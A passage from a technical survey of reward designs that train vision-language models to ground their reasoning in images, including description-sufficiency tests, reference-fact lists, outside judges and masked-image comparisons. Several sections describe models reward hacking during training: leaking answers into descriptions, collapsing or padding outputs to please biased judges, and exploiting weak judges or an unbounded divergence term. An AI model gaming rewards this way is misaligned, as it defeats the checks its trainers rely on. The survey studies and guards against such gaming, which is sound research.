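The scores also changed considerably between versions of the paper. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions, the 7B model with Vision-SR1 fell from 49.1 to 40.7 and the answer-only model fell from 47.7 to 39.8. Both changes are much larger than the gap between the methods. The earlier version also reported scores after a short round of imitation training before reinforcement learning. The 3B model averaged 50.8 after imitation training on the eight benchmarks then in use, compared with 50.6 after answer-only reinforcement learning and 52.9 after Vision-SR1. Most of the improvement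 over the untrained model therefore came from imitation, but the current table omits the scores from that stage.

The two methods also differ in more than the reward. The answer-only model goes straight to its reasoning, while the Vision-SR1 model writes a description first. Describing the image before reasoning might help even without a reward for the description, and the accuracy table can't separate that effect from the effect of the reward.

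### The language shortcut rate

Li and colleagues also tried to measure how often a model gets the right answer without having described the image adequately. They gave each description and its question to Gemini 2.5 Flash and checked whether it could reach the reference answer. Their measure, the language shortcut rate, is the percentage of all questions on which the model's answer is right but Gemini's answer from the description is wrong, so a lower rate is better.

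They printed the rate for each of the seven benchmarks along with an average. The averages don't match the columns.

| Model | Visual reward | Printed average | Mean of the seven columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | yes | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| 3B | no | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| 7B | yes | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| 7B | no | 10.1 | 8.7 |

The visual reward did not change the 7B model's average rate. The rate fell on three benchmarks, rose on three and stayed the same on one. The 3B model's rate fell by 0.7 points, not the printed 1.0, and it improved on five of the seven benchmarks.

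The averages may be left over from a table with another column. The earlier version of the paper also tested accuracy on an eighth benchmark, MM-Vet. A shortcut rate there of about 17% with the reward and 20% without would reproduce the printed averages of both models. I can't confirm this. If so, all of the 7B model's improvement came from a benchmark that is no longer in the table.

Either way, the result only weakly supports the claim that the reward reduces shortcuts. The measure is similar to the reward but uses a stronger solver, so it should be one of the easier things for this training to improve. Yet the 7B model's average didn't change. The model answers about 52% of the questions correctly, so roughly one in six of its correct answers comes with a description that wasn't enough for Gemini to answer the question.

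Some of those cases may be Gemini's mistakes, since it can fail to solve a hard geometry problem even from a correct description. Missed shortcuts are harder to spot. If the description leaks the answer, Gemini copies it and the case isn't counted as a shortcut, so a model could reach a rate of zero by stating its answer in every description. The misread description with bars at 30 and 60 also counts as adequate.

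Li and colleagues ran a more independent check with ViLP, a benchmark that asks each question about some images where general knowledge gives the answer and others where it doesn't. The 7B Qwen model scored 51.3 with the answer-only reward and 52.6 with Vision-SR1, and MiMo-VL-7B went from 58.2 to 59.3. These gains are about as large as the Qwen models' average gain on ordinary benchmarks, so they don't suggest that Vision-SR1 specifically reduces shortcuts.

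### Describing first, with and without a reward

An earlier method, *Visionary-R1* (Xia, Zang and colleagues, 2025), makes it possible to separate the reward from the habit of describing the image first. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write a description, then reasoning, then an answer, and gave a reward of 0.1 if a solver could answer the question from the description. Li and colleagues say the solver was an outside text-only model, and give this as a reason for not retraining Visionary-R1 on their own data. But Xia and colleagues say it was the language half of the model being trained. The two methods are therefore very similar, and they have not been compared directly on the same data.

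Xia and colleagues started from ordinary GRPO, added the description to the output format, and then added the reward. They did this twice, training once on chart questions (ChartQA) and once on questions about everyday scenes (A-OKVQA), and tested on two benchmarks each time.

| Test benchmark | Training questions | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with description | GRPO with description and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
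| MathVista | charts | 61.5 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| MathVision | charts | 19.1 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| MMStar | scenes | 52.4 | 54.2 | 60.4 | 62.9 |
| MMBench | scenes | 82.1 | 82.6 | 85.5 | 87.6 |

Asking for a description raised the score by 3.9 points on average, and rewarding it added another 2.1, so the description format accounts for nearly two thirds of the improvement over GRPO. The reward is still useful, and its gain is consistent, between 1.8 and 2.5 points on every benchmark. I expect a similar split in Vision-SR1, where the format and the reward together raised the Qwen models' scores by about 1.6 points.

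An example from Xia and colleagues illustrates what the reward may add. The image is a stem-and-leaf plot, which lists numbers by splitting off their last digit, and the question is how many shipments had exactly 56 boxes. Without the reward, the model's description explains how to read such a plot but includes none of its data. With the reward, the description correctly lists all eleven values, so a solver could see that 56 isn't among them. Both models correctly answer 0, but only the second description gives a reader enough to check that answer. Xia and colleagues chose this example, so it doesn't show how often the reward has this effect.

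Another of the paper's examples asks for the top predator in a food web, with birds, crayfish, fish and "none of the above" as options. The description names the organisms and explains that arrows run from prey to predator, but it leaves out which organisms the arrows connect. A solver that knows something about ponds would probably still choose birds, the correct answer, from general knowledge.

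### When the answer gets into the description

Visionary-R1 also reports a case of reasoning moving into the description during training. GRPO usually penalizes a model for drifting too far from its starting version, and a coefficient sets the strength of the penalty. With a constant coefficient of 0.008, the model learned to put a short chain of reasoning where the description should be and leave the reasoning section empty. With a constant 0.04, training collapsed in another way, and the model produced long, meaningless text.

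Xia and colleagues got better results by starting with a strong penalty and gradually relaxing it than by keeping it constant. The MathVista score was 60.7 with a constant coefficient of 0.008, 60.9 with a constant coefficient of 0.04, 63.4 when the coefficient fell linearly, and 64.6 when it followed a cosine curve. They say both gradual schedules effectively alleviate the leak, but they don't report how many descriptions contained reasoning or answers in any run.

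Their other defence is to instruct the solver to check, before answering, whether the text contains answers, explanations or reasoning, such as sentences with "because" or "therefore". If it does, the solver must reply "Hacking Sample", which doesn't match the reference answer and so gets no reward. Xia and colleagues don't say whether they used this instruction in the run where the reasoning moved.

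The instruction has the same weakness as the yes/no judge. It relies on the language half of a three-billion-parameter model to detect a leak, and a leak can be worded as an observation. For example, "The last bar is 30 higher than the first" doesn't contain "because" and sounds like a description of the chart.

It is also hard to distinguish describing the image from leaking the answer. In one of Xia and colleagues' examples, a chart shows that online sales made up 17.5% of retail sales in 2013 and 23.2% in 2018. The question asks for the predicted increase by 2018, and the reference answer is 23.2. The model's description gives both figures, so it contains the reference answer, but leaving out the 2018 figure would make it a bad description. Mistakes in the labels also affect the test. The increase is actually 5.7 percentage points, so a solver that subtracted the two correct figures would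 get no reward.

Asking the solver a second question about the same image would give a rough measure of leakage. A description with all three bar heights lets the solver answer "What were sales in 2022?", while "a rise of 30" does not. This test would also catch the misread description if the second question asked for the height of the 2021 bar.

### Questions the writer has not seen

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write image captions with a reward based on that idea. The captioning model gets the image and a general instruction to describe it, but no question. A separate text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone, and the caption's reward is the share it answers correctly. Because the captioning model isn't given the questions, it can't write down an answer instead of the facts unless it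 happens to predict the question.

Xing and colleagues also took steps against guessing and general knowledge. They shuffled the options each time, because language models tend to favour certain positions, and averaged the result over several attempts. The average score on five benchmarks was 47.3 with one attempt per caption, 48.4 with four and 48.3 with eight. Before training, they tested each question on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with and without the image and kept it only if the model was right with the image and wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images.

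The filter works well on questions whose answers the model knows, but it is less reliable on questions that are easy to guess. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time without the image, a single attempt will still let that question through 40% of the time.

Xing and colleagues evaluated the captions by having a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct answer benchmark questions from them. They also trained two captioners on feedback from a judge that could see the image.

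| Captioner | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 39.9 |
| 3B, with the reward model UnifiedReward as judge | 38.4 |
| 3B, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as judge | 42.5 |
| 3B, CapRL | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 48.3 |

The two judges had opposite length biases. UnifiedReward scored short captions higher, and the captioner trained on it wrote less and less until its whole output was ":description". Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored long captions higher, and its captioner learned to add passages unrelated to the image. The second case is closer to a model judging itself, because that captioner started out as the same model as its judge.

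This comparison favors CapRL because the evaluation is itself a sufficiency test with nearly the same solver. Xing and colleagues got better evidence by training new vision-language models on captions and testing those models directly on images. With a fixed set of one million training images, models trained on CapRL's captions averaged 58.7 over twelve benchmarks, compared with 56.7 for models trained on the original captions. On another fixed set, the scores were 59.9 and 57.1. CapRL's captions evidently contain more useful information about the images, though nobody counted the false statements in them.

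One question per image gives most of the benefit. Training on 20,000 images with one question each raised the captioner's score on the five benchmarks from 40.6 to 48.0, and using two or three questions per image raised it to 48.5. I suspect that hiding the question from the captioner matters more than asking many questions, but testing that would require a captioner that saw the question first.

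A reasoning model can't use this design unchanged, because it has to know the question to answer it. The program could have the model describe the image first and reveal the question afterwards, but the descriptions would be longer and full of irrelevant detail. Or it could show the model one question and score its description on another.

### Cycles that need no reference answer

The rewards above all depend on a reference answer. Another family of methods needs none and instead checks whether the model can return to its starting point. *R-C2*, by Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), addresses these models' tendency to contradict themselves when given the same content once as an image and once as text. The model starts from an answer and works backwards to a question with that answer. It then switches from one form of the content to the other, answers the question, and earns a reward if it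 gets the original answer.

For the bar chart, the model might start from the answer 30, use the image to write the question "How much did sales rise from 2021 to 2023?", and then answer it from a table of the same figures. If the table also gives 30, the cycle closes and the model gets the reward. If the model had misread the bars as 30 and 70, it would have started from 40, the table would still give 30, and the model would get no reward. The misreading with bars at 30 and 60 would also pass this test, because the difference is still 30.

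Zhang and colleagues prefer this to the common practice of sampling several answers and treating the majority as correct, which reinforces an error whenever the majority is wrong. The largest accuracy gain they report is 7.6 points. Training was short, with four rollouts per question and at most 100 steps, according to the supplement to *R-C2*. On their project page, they report that the most useful training examples were those on which the image and text versions disagreed most. That makes sense, because a model that already gets the same answer from both versions closes the cycle every time and receives no signal.

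A closed cycle doesn't prove that the answer was right, because the model can make the same mistake with both forms of the content and recover the same wrong answer. Here the answer can also leak through the question. "What is 15 plus 15?" leads back to 30 without the chart, so a method of this kind needs some check that the question depends on the content.

*Generalized CycleGRPO for Fine-Grained Multimodal Understanding and Grounding* (2026) applies the idea to parts of an image. The model describes a region, then tries several times to locate it from the description, and the description's reward rises with the average accuracy of those attempts. The reward also includes checks for leakage and repetition that don't need a reference text. The most obvious leak would be a description that gives the region's coordinates. Unlike in Vision-SR1, the solver sees the image, so a false description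 is more likely to fail. For example, "the red car on the left" would not help the solver find a blue car on the right. But a description with false details can still lead the solver to the region if nothing else in the image fits it better.

### A sufficient description from the wrong source

Even a description that is true, complete and free of leaks may not be based on the input it is supposed to describe. The best evidence comes from models that take sound as well as images. Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, studied questions about the audio of a video clip, such as which instrument is playing. The instrument on screen is usually the one on the soundtrack, so a model can look at a cello, write that it hears a cello, and pass a sufficiency test without using the audio.

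To find out which source the models used, Ma and Lin took pairs of clips that had different answers to the same question and combined each image with each soundtrack. They measured how strongly the models preferred one answer to the other in each combination, and how much swapping the image or the sound changed that preference. For a question about sound, swapping the image should change nothing, but in two families of models the image accounted for about half of the total effect.

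Ma and Lin also trained models with rewards that required a frozen judge to answer from the description alone. This did not remove the shortcut. The audio's influence on the answer grew, but the estimated increase in the image's influence was larger. Training directly on the swapped clips, with the correct answer always following the sound, did help. On held-out questions, it cut the image's share of the effect by 59.9%, and when sound and image disagreed, the model's answers followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often.

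## Checking the reasoning against reference facts and outside judges

A sufficiency test uses only one fact from outside the model, the reference answer, so a false statement passes whenever it leaves the answer unchanged. The training program can catch more false statements if someone also supplies reference facts about the image, or if an outside model checks the claims in the reasoning. Either way, the trained model no longer determines which statements count as true. But outside models can also make mistakes, and the reference facts can be incomplete.

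### A list of facts made before training

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-R1*, first checked whether rewarding only the final answer improves how a model reads diagrams. (A different paper has the same short name.) They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B this way on geometry problems, and three annotators examined its reasoning on 50 test problems before and after training. Correct answers rose from 30 to 38, but correct readings of the diagram rose only from 22 to 24. The model misread something the solution needed on 15 of the 38 problems it answered correctly.

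To address this, Xiao and colleagues made a one-time list of facts about each image. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro attempt the 2,101 training problems in Geometry3K, a set of geometry questions with diagrams, and kept the solutions that reached the right answer. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-32B, then extracted the statements about the diagram, such as the length of a line or a right angle between two lines. This left 1,442 problems, each with a list of facts.

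During training, the 32B model reads each rollout and decides, fact by fact, whether the rollout reflects it accurately. The visual reward is the share of the list that the rollout covers:

r_v = (listed facts stated correctly) / (all listed facts)

The program multiplies r_v by a weight and adds it to the rewards for the answer and the format, along with a penalty for repeated phrases. The judge compares two texts and doesn't see the image. This is easier than checking a description against a picture, but the judge is more than four times the size of the model in training.

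### Scoring the bar chart

Suppose the reference solution for the bar chart includes the values of all three bars. The list then contains three facts: sales were 40 in 2021, 55 in 2022 and 70 in 2023.

| Statements in the rollout | Facts matched | Visual reward |
|---|---|---|
| The bars are at 40, 55 and 70. | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| The bars are at 30, 55 and 70. | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
| The 2021 bar is at 40 and the 2023 bar at 70. | 2 of 3 | 0.67 |
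| The bars are at 40, 55 and 70, and the axis starts at zero. | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| The bars are at 40, 55 and 70, and a fourth bar shows 2024. | 3 of 3 | 1 |

A response that misreads the 2021 bar loses a third of the reward, whether or not the error changes the answer. The response from the introduction that misread the chart and put the bars at 30 and 60 passed the sufficiency test but gets 0 here.

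The rollout that mentions only the 2021 and 2023 bars makes no mistake, and the question doesn't require the 2022 bar. It still gets the same reward as the rollout with a false reading, because the formula scores a missing fact the same as a wrong one. A judge could separate them by giving 1 for a correct statement, 0 for an omission and −1 for a false statement. The rollout with the omission would then score 0.67 and the one with the false reading 0.33.

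Statements that aren't on the list don't affect the reward, whether they are true, like the remark about the axis, or false, like the invented bar for 2024. The reward measures only how much of the list a rollout covers.

Like Vision-SR1's sufficiency test, the list favours longer responses. This may explain why the visual reward made responses more repetitive in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, which led them to add the penalty.

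The list also favors the response with a bad reasoning step among the four from the introduction, which all answer 30. If their other rewards are equal, r_v alone determines their advantages. The bad-step response mentions all three bars and scores 1, the switched-answer and cued responses mention two and score 0.67, and the misread response scores 0. After normalization, the advantages are +1.15 for the bad-step response, +0.23 for the switched-answer and cued responses, and −1.61 for the misread response. The update rightly discourages the misreading, but it most encourages the response that assumes a rise always repeats.

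If the list contained only the two bars the question needs, the misread response would get −1.73 and the other three +0.58, the same rewards a perfect judge of grounding would give. Xiao and colleagues take their facts from worked solutions rather than captions to keep the lists relevant, but a solution can still mention more than the question requires.

They also checked the lists by hand and found minor errors in the facts for 4 of 100 problems. Of 99 facts from 30 problems, 81 could only have come from the image, 10 required some reasoning, and 8 were already in the question text, so a model could match those 8 without looking at the diagram. They chose Geometry3K over another geometry dataset, GeoQA+, because only 29 of 114 facts in GeoQA+ came from the image.

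### What the list added

Xiao and colleagues tested each variant on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general visual reasoning. The averages below are calculated from their scores.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4 |
| GRPO | 50.6 |
| GRPO with repetition penalty | 51.7 |
| GRPO with visual reward | 51.6 |
| GRPO with both | 53.0 |
| GRPO with a 32B vision-language model as judge | 51.0 |

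The full method beats ordinary GRPO by 2.4 points. The repetition penalty accounts for about one point of that, and adding the visual reward gains another 1.4. Removing either part slightly raises the score on EMMA, which covers mathematics, science and coding, although according to the paper's text, removing either one lowers accuracy on every benchmark.

Xiao and colleagues also call the method data-efficient because it outperforms Vision-R1, which used about 200,000 examples. But ordinary GRPO on the same 1,442 problems matches Vision-R1, and both average 51.5 on the six benchmarks where both have scores. The visual reward therefore doesn't explain why so little data is enough.

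They measured grounding as well as accuracy. On the same 50 problems as before, the model trained with the full method read the diagram correctly on 30, compared with 22 for the untrained model and 24 for the model trained only on answers. It succeeded on ten problems where the untrained model had failed, and failed on two where the untrained model had succeeded. This improvement over the untrained model is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the test doesn't compare the full method with answer-only training, and the difference of six problems between them could easily be chance. People did the checking, so the result doesn't depend on the judge that gave the reward.

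The benefit depended on the strength of the judge. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the 32B text model with a 7B one, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one on two benchmarks, MathVerse (46.1 against 47.4) and MathVision (24.2 against 25.1). With weak judges, the visual reward rose quickly and levelled off early, which they interpret as reward gaming.

Random errors did much less damage. Xiao and colleagues flipped 20% of the 32B judge's verdicts at random, and the trained model still averaged higher than one trained with ordinary GRPO. If each verdict flips with probability 0.2, a rollout that covers a share r of the list scores 0.2 + 0.6r on average, so better coverage still earns more. A weak judge's mistakes, however, depend on the wording of the response, and the model can learn which wording produces them.

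### A rubric with a reference solution

A list of facts doesn't cover the steps that connect them. *Genesis* (2026) describes a family of vision-language models trained with a rubric, a set of criteria that a judge scores separately. The judge, Qwen3-32B, gives each response three scores between 0 and 1. One is for whether each step follows from earlier ones, another is for whether neighbouring steps contradict each other, and the third is for how complete the response is compared with a reference solution.

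The program computes completeness by matching the response's steps to the reference's steps in order and averaging how well each reference step is covered. Unmatched reference steps count as 0. Like the list of facts, this rewards coverage and doesn't penalise additions. The matching depends on semantic similarity, and "the 2021 bar is at 30" is very similar to "the 2021 bar is at 40". A loose similarity measure could therefore give a misreading most of the credit that a correct reading would get.

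The reference solutions accompany synthetic images. An image generator edits an existing picture so that the answer to a question changes, then produces variants that differ in features such as lighting and background. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes three to six sentences of reasoning for each variant. The prompt gives Gemini the final answer and requires the reasoning to lead to it, so the answer will be correct even if Gemini has misread something in the picture.

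At 32 billion parameters, the researchers compared the rubric with answer-only training on the same data and with the same computing budget.

| Benchmark | Answer-only reward | Rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicVista | 66.22 | 68.46 | 2.24 |
| ZeroBench-Sub | 28.44 | 29.94 | 1.50 |
| EMMA | 45.23 | 46.48 | 1.25 |
| MMMU | 75.22 | 75.44 | 0.22 |
| MathVista | 82.20 | 82.40 | 0.20 |
| MMMU-Pro | 66.42 | 66.47 | 0.05 |

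The average gain is 0.9 points. The two largest gains are on LogicVista and ZeroBench-Sub, where the scores are consistent with tests of 447 and 334 questions, so these gains would be ten and five more correct answers. On MMMU-Pro, the finished model beats the untrained one by 18.6 points, but almost all of that gain comes from the training data and the answer reward.

This comparison also introduces all three rubric scores at once, so it can't show what the reference solution contributed. *Genesis* reports accuracy and doesn't count false statements in the reasoning. The nearest thing to a test of grounding is HallusionBench, which measures how easily visual illusions and prior expectations mislead a model. The 32B model scored 75.0 on it before training and 74.6 after.

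### Checking where the model points

Outside models can also supply facts during training, for any objects the response mentions. In *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025) train a model to write the coordinates of the objects it refers to. Their verifier, Argos, passes each object's name to a detector, which draws a box around the object, and a segmentation model then traces its outline. Each point the model gives earns 1 if it falls inside the outline and 0 otherwise, and the location reward is the average over all points. For charts and other drawn images, where the detector may not work well, Argos replaces it with a model trained to point at things.

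Argos also gives a larger vision-language model the image, the question and the reasoning, and uses the probability that model assigns to the response's answer as the reasoning score. A response earns the location and reasoning rewards only if its answer is correct. This gate may be harder to game than a plain sum of the rewards. The weights are 1 for the answer, 1 for location and 0.1 for the reasoning score, so a correct answer with half its points in the right place and a reasoning score of 0.9 gets (1 + 0.5 + 0.09) / 2.1 ≈ 0.76.

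On the bar chart, the model could place its point in the middle of the 2021 bar and incorrectly write that the bar is at 30. The point would still get full credit, because the location reward checks only whether the model found the right object. The reasoning score may miss the error too, because the larger model can read the chart itself and give the correct answer a high probability whatever the reasoning contains.

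Tan and colleagues removed the two extra rewards one after the other in a small experiment with about 1,500 training examples. The average score across eight benchmarks was 53.3 with both, 52.5 without the reasoning reward and 52.3 with the answer reward alone. Adding the location reward raised scores on four benchmarks, lowered them on three and left one unchanged. Adding the reasoning reward, despite its small weight, raised scores on seven. Differences this small could be noise, and the scores measure task success rather than grounding.

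Tan and colleagues tracked location accuracy in a separate experiment. They trained on counting questions and tested on 1,500 examples of other kinds. With only the answer reward, location accuracy dropped rapidly, and the share of correct answers also fell. The runs with and without the verifier both started from a model that had learned to write coordinates when it was trained to imitate worked examples, so the verifier may mainly have preserved that skill. The location measure also seems to be the one the reward uses, which makes this weaker evidence than a check by people.

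### Checking which sense the reasoning draws on

Ma and Lin's cello example requires another kind of fact, which is whether an answer should come from the picture or the sound. For videos of people interacting, *CogniRoute* (Shen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to label each training question in advance by whether its answer depends on what is visible, what is audible, both together, or a conflict between the two.

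During training, a frozen judge, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores the reasoning as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and gives 0 if the answer is wrong. To score 1, the reasoning must contain concrete observations from the right source and link them to the answer. If the question needs both sources, the reasoning must also describe correctly whether they agree. To guard against simple keyword matching, the judge counts "The speaker sounds hesitant" as an observation, but not "from the audio" on its own.

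The judge's prompt contains the question, the answer, the reasoning and the labels, but not the video. The judge can confirm that the reasoning mentions a hesitant voice, but cannot check whether the voice was hesitant. A model that guesses the sound from the picture, as in the cello example, could therefore get full marks. The misread response to the bar chart would also score well, since it gives concrete readings from the image and derives its answer from them.

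Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 50.1% to 59.4% on a benchmark of 800 human-verified questions. It used three equally weighted rewards: one for the answer, one from this judge, and one for attending to the right part of the clip. Shen and colleagues compared versions that update different parts of the model, but all used the same three rewards, so the comparison doesn't show how much the judge contributed. The accuracy figures also don't show whether the observations in the reasoning are true.

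### How far to trust the outside models

The four methods differ in when they need outside models and in whether those models see the image during training.

| Method | Before training | For each rollout | Sees the image during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Gemini solves each problem, and a text model extracts the facts | 32B text model | no |
| *Genesis* | An image generator makes variants, and Gemini writes the reasoning | 32B text model | no |
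| Tan and colleagues | No reference facts | A model that selects the checks, detection and segmentation models, and a larger vision-language model | yes |
| Shen and colleagues | Gemini records the evidence in each clip and labels the question | Frozen judge such as Gemini 3.1 Pro | no |

An outside standard should help most with misreadings that a model would repeat when judging its own reasoning. These may be common, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B misread something essential in 28 of the 50 geometry problems before training. A list of reference facts made in advance also stays the same throughout training.

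Xiao and colleagues' lists have a low error rate, 4 problems in 100, partly because the team had Gemini solve each problem and discarded the solutions with wrong answers. Misreadings that don't change the answer still get through this filter.

The other two sets of references went through weaker checks. Shen and colleagues had Gemini write reasoning for each training example and kept the example only if Gemini's final answer matched the original, but the prompt already included that answer. In *Genesis*, two vision-language models independently read the answer from each edited image, and the program keeps the image only if they agree. Their prompt, however, includes the answer that a successful edit would produce. A model that can't make out the picture could pass either check by repeating the answer in its prompt.

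These models are much less reliable without such help. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 44% of the questions correctly on Shen and colleagues' benchmark. It scored 37% on UNREAL, a human-verified benchmark that *Genesis* built with a similar image-editing process. Even on UNREAL's perception questions, it scored 43.5%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 54.3%. The questions are deliberately difficult, and answering one is a different task from checking a sentence against an image, but a judge that looks at the image has to interpret the same kinds of scenes.

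Xiao and colleagues' experiments show more directly how well an outside vision-language judge works in training. When they judged responses with Qwen2.5-VL-32B instead of the list, the average score was 51.0, compared with 51.7 with the repetition penalty and no visual reward. On WeMath, a mathematics benchmark, the score was 66.3 with this judge and 70.4 without any visual reward. They attribute the poor result to reward gaming. The judge was more than four times the size of the model it trained, so size alone didn't prevent the problem.

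Unlike the random flips in the noise experiment, an error in a reference list affects every rollout for that question in the same way. If the list put the 2021 bar at 45, a rollout that correctly read 40 would lose a third of its visual reward, while one that misread the bar as 45 would receive the full visual reward. With errors in only 4% of lists, the effect should be small. It could be larger when the trained model and the model that wrote the list tend to make the same mistake, because the reward would then reinforce that mistake.

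## Rewarding the model for using the image

A list of reference facts lets a judge catch false statements, but someone has to make the list for every image. Other rewards measure whether the model's output depends on the image, or whether the model returns to the image while it reasons, without checking whether the reasoning is true. These rewards target a failure in long responses, where the model gradually stops using the image and continues with whatever its own earlier text makes likely.

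### What happens as the reasoning gets longer

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) cut off the reasoning of three vision-language models at commas, full stops or line breaks, made the models answer at once, and compared accuracy at different cutting points. Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, levelled off and then fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, it ended more than two points below its peak.

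They also had GPT-5 sort the wrong answers of one of the models, Vision-R1, by main cause. Misreadings of the image accounted for 55% and faulty logic for 33%. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) manually sorted 200 wrong answers from a three-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% to perception.

Neither count shows that long reasoning causes the misreadings. Tian and colleagues report that 32% of the perception errors were recoverable, meaning that the model would have answered correctly if stopped earlier. But a case counts as recoverable if any earlier cut gives the right answer, and nobody knows in advance which cut to use. With a single cut, between 4.5% and 8.8% of the errors were recoverable, depending on where the cut was made. The count also includes only failures, so it rises with lucky guesses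 after an early stop but doesn't subtract right answers that stopping early would have spoiled. The accuracy curve includes both kinds of case, and its late decline is small.

Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call visual forgetting. They measured the share of attention the model gave to the image as it wrote each token. In an example from MathVerse, that share fell almost to nothing. Some fall is unavoidable, because the shares add up to one and the text keeps growing. But if a prompt had 600 image tokens and 100 text tokens and the model attended to all tokens equally, the image's share would drop only from 86% to 63% after 250 tokens of reasoning, so this dilution can't explain a fall to almost nothing.

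Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the model received the image again four times during its reasoning. Accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning. Inserting sentences such as "I have to look back" helped less.

### Quizzing the model partway through

Showing the image repeatedly slows the finished model down, so Tian and colleagues also developed a training method, Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO). Before training, GPT-5 looks at each image without its question and writes 20 short claims about it, half of them false. For the bar chart, a true claim might be that the 2021 bar is the shortest, and a false one that the chart has four bars. During training, the program picks 20 random points in each rollout. At each point it cuts off the reasoning, adds a claim, and asks the model, which still has the image as input, whether the claim is correct.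 The perception reward is a weighted share of correct verdicts:

R_perc = Σ w_k s_k / Σ w_k, where w_k = exp(1.5 × a_k / T)

Here s_k is 1 if verdict k is right and 0 if it is wrong, a_k is the position of the cut, and T is the length of the reasoning. Later verdicts count for more. If a rollout were tested on three claims, after 10%, 50% and 90% of its reasoning, their weights would be 1.16, 2.12 and 3.86. Getting only the first verdict wrong would give a reward of 0.84, while getting only the last one wrong would give 0.46. The program multiplies this reward by 0.1 and gives it only if the final answer is correct.

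The balanced claims fix a problem with EMO-R3's yes/no question, because a model that says "yes" to everything now gets half its verdicts wrong. The correct verdicts also come from outside the trained model, and when people checked the claims for 250 examples, 96.8% of the labels were right.

But the reward scores how well the model can still read the image after writing its reasoning, rather than scoring the sentences themselves. The response that misreads the bars as 30 and 60 might lose credit on a claim about the height of the 2021 bar, but it would lose nothing on claims about the number, colour or order of the bars.

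Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 55.9 on ten benchmarks when trained with VAPO, compared with 51.5 when trained with ordinary GRPO. Training with VAPO took about half an hour longer than the usual 19 hours. Tian and colleagues then varied the claims in smaller runs that used 5,000 training examples and six test benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 49.0 |
| VAPO, claims that rest on outside knowledge or logic | 49.8 |
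| VAPO, claims related to the question | 50.6 |
| VAPO, claims written by the model in training | 51.9 |
| VAPO, GPT-5's claims about visible details | 52.5 |

Using the claims as extra training questions for GRPO gave only 49.3, so the benefit doesn't come simply from more data. Claims related to the question did worse than unrelated ones, probably because the model could judge them from its own reasoning without looking at the image. This makes it hard to choose claims, because those that would test the facts the answer depends on are also the easiest to judge from the text.

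Tian and colleagues' experiments only partly support the idea that VAPO works by preventing forgetting. Giving all verdicts equal weight lowered the ten-benchmark average from 55.9 to 53.8, which suggests that the late verdicts matter. However, putting all the claims in the first 60% of the reasoning lowered the score by only 0.7 points in the smaller runs. When they increased the number of claims per rollout from one to 20, accuracy rose by 4.8 points on questions with short responses and 4.5 points on questions with long responses. If forgetting were the main problem, the long responses should have gained more. VAPO may mostly teach the model to read images better in general.

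A model could raise the perception reward by writing very little, since it is less likely to lose track of the image when its reasoning is short. To prevent this, Tian and colleagues give the reward only for correct answers. This condition made little difference. When they relaxed it during training until wrong answers earned the full reward, the average was 52.3 instead of 52.5. A model could also copy many facts about the image into its reasoning and judge the claims from those facts instead of the image. The trained model's responses averaged 284 tokens, against 291 for Vision-R1, so there is no sign of padding.

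### Comparing the whole image with a masked one

If a model uses the image, hiding part of it should change what the model writes. Wang and colleagues built this idea into a method called PAPO, short for Perception-Aware Policy Optimization. After each rollout, the program covers 60% of the image in blank patches and computes how probable the same text would have been. With o for the text, q for the question and I for the image, the comparison is

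r = π(o | q, I) / π(o | q, I_mask)

where π is the probability that the model assigns. PAPO then adds a multiple of r − log r − 1 to the training objective. Wang and colleagues use this expression to estimate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

Suppose the model gives the sentence "The 2021 bar is at 40" a probability of 0.6 with the whole chart and 0.2 with the masked one. Then r is 3 and the term is 3 − ln 3 − 1 ≈ 0.90. A sentence that is equally probable with both images has r = 1 and adds nothing.

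The sentence "The 2021 bar is at 30" would also add 0.90 if its probabilities were 0.6 and 0.2. The model got that number from the chart too, but misread it. PAPO therefore discourages text that ignores the image but not text that misreads it. An irrelevant remark about the colour of the bars also counts, because its probability drops when the bars disappear.

The comparison also cannot single out the cued response, whose answer of 30 came from the earlier reader's remark. Once the text contains both bar heights, 30 is the obvious next number with or without the chart, just as in an honest response.

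PAPO adds its term directly to the objective rather than to the reward, so GRPO doesn't compare it with the group average, and it applies to rollouts with wrong answers as well as right ones. The answer reward has to discourage image-dependent mistakes, and it can't do so when a mistake leads to the right answer.

A model can also increase the term without reading the image any better, by becoming worse at predicting the text from the masked image. Wang and colleagues warn that the model may "hack" the term in this way because the divergence has no upper limit. In their experience, entropy rises with both the whole and the masked image when a model collapses, meaning that it spreads its probability over more and more tokens. They therefore added a penalty on both entropies. This discourages random output, but a model could still avoid the penalty by writing something confident and different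 whenever it detects blank patches.

Wang and colleagues compared training with and without PAPO, using the same data and answer reward. DAPO is a variant of GRPO. Each score in the table is the average of nine results from eight benchmarks.

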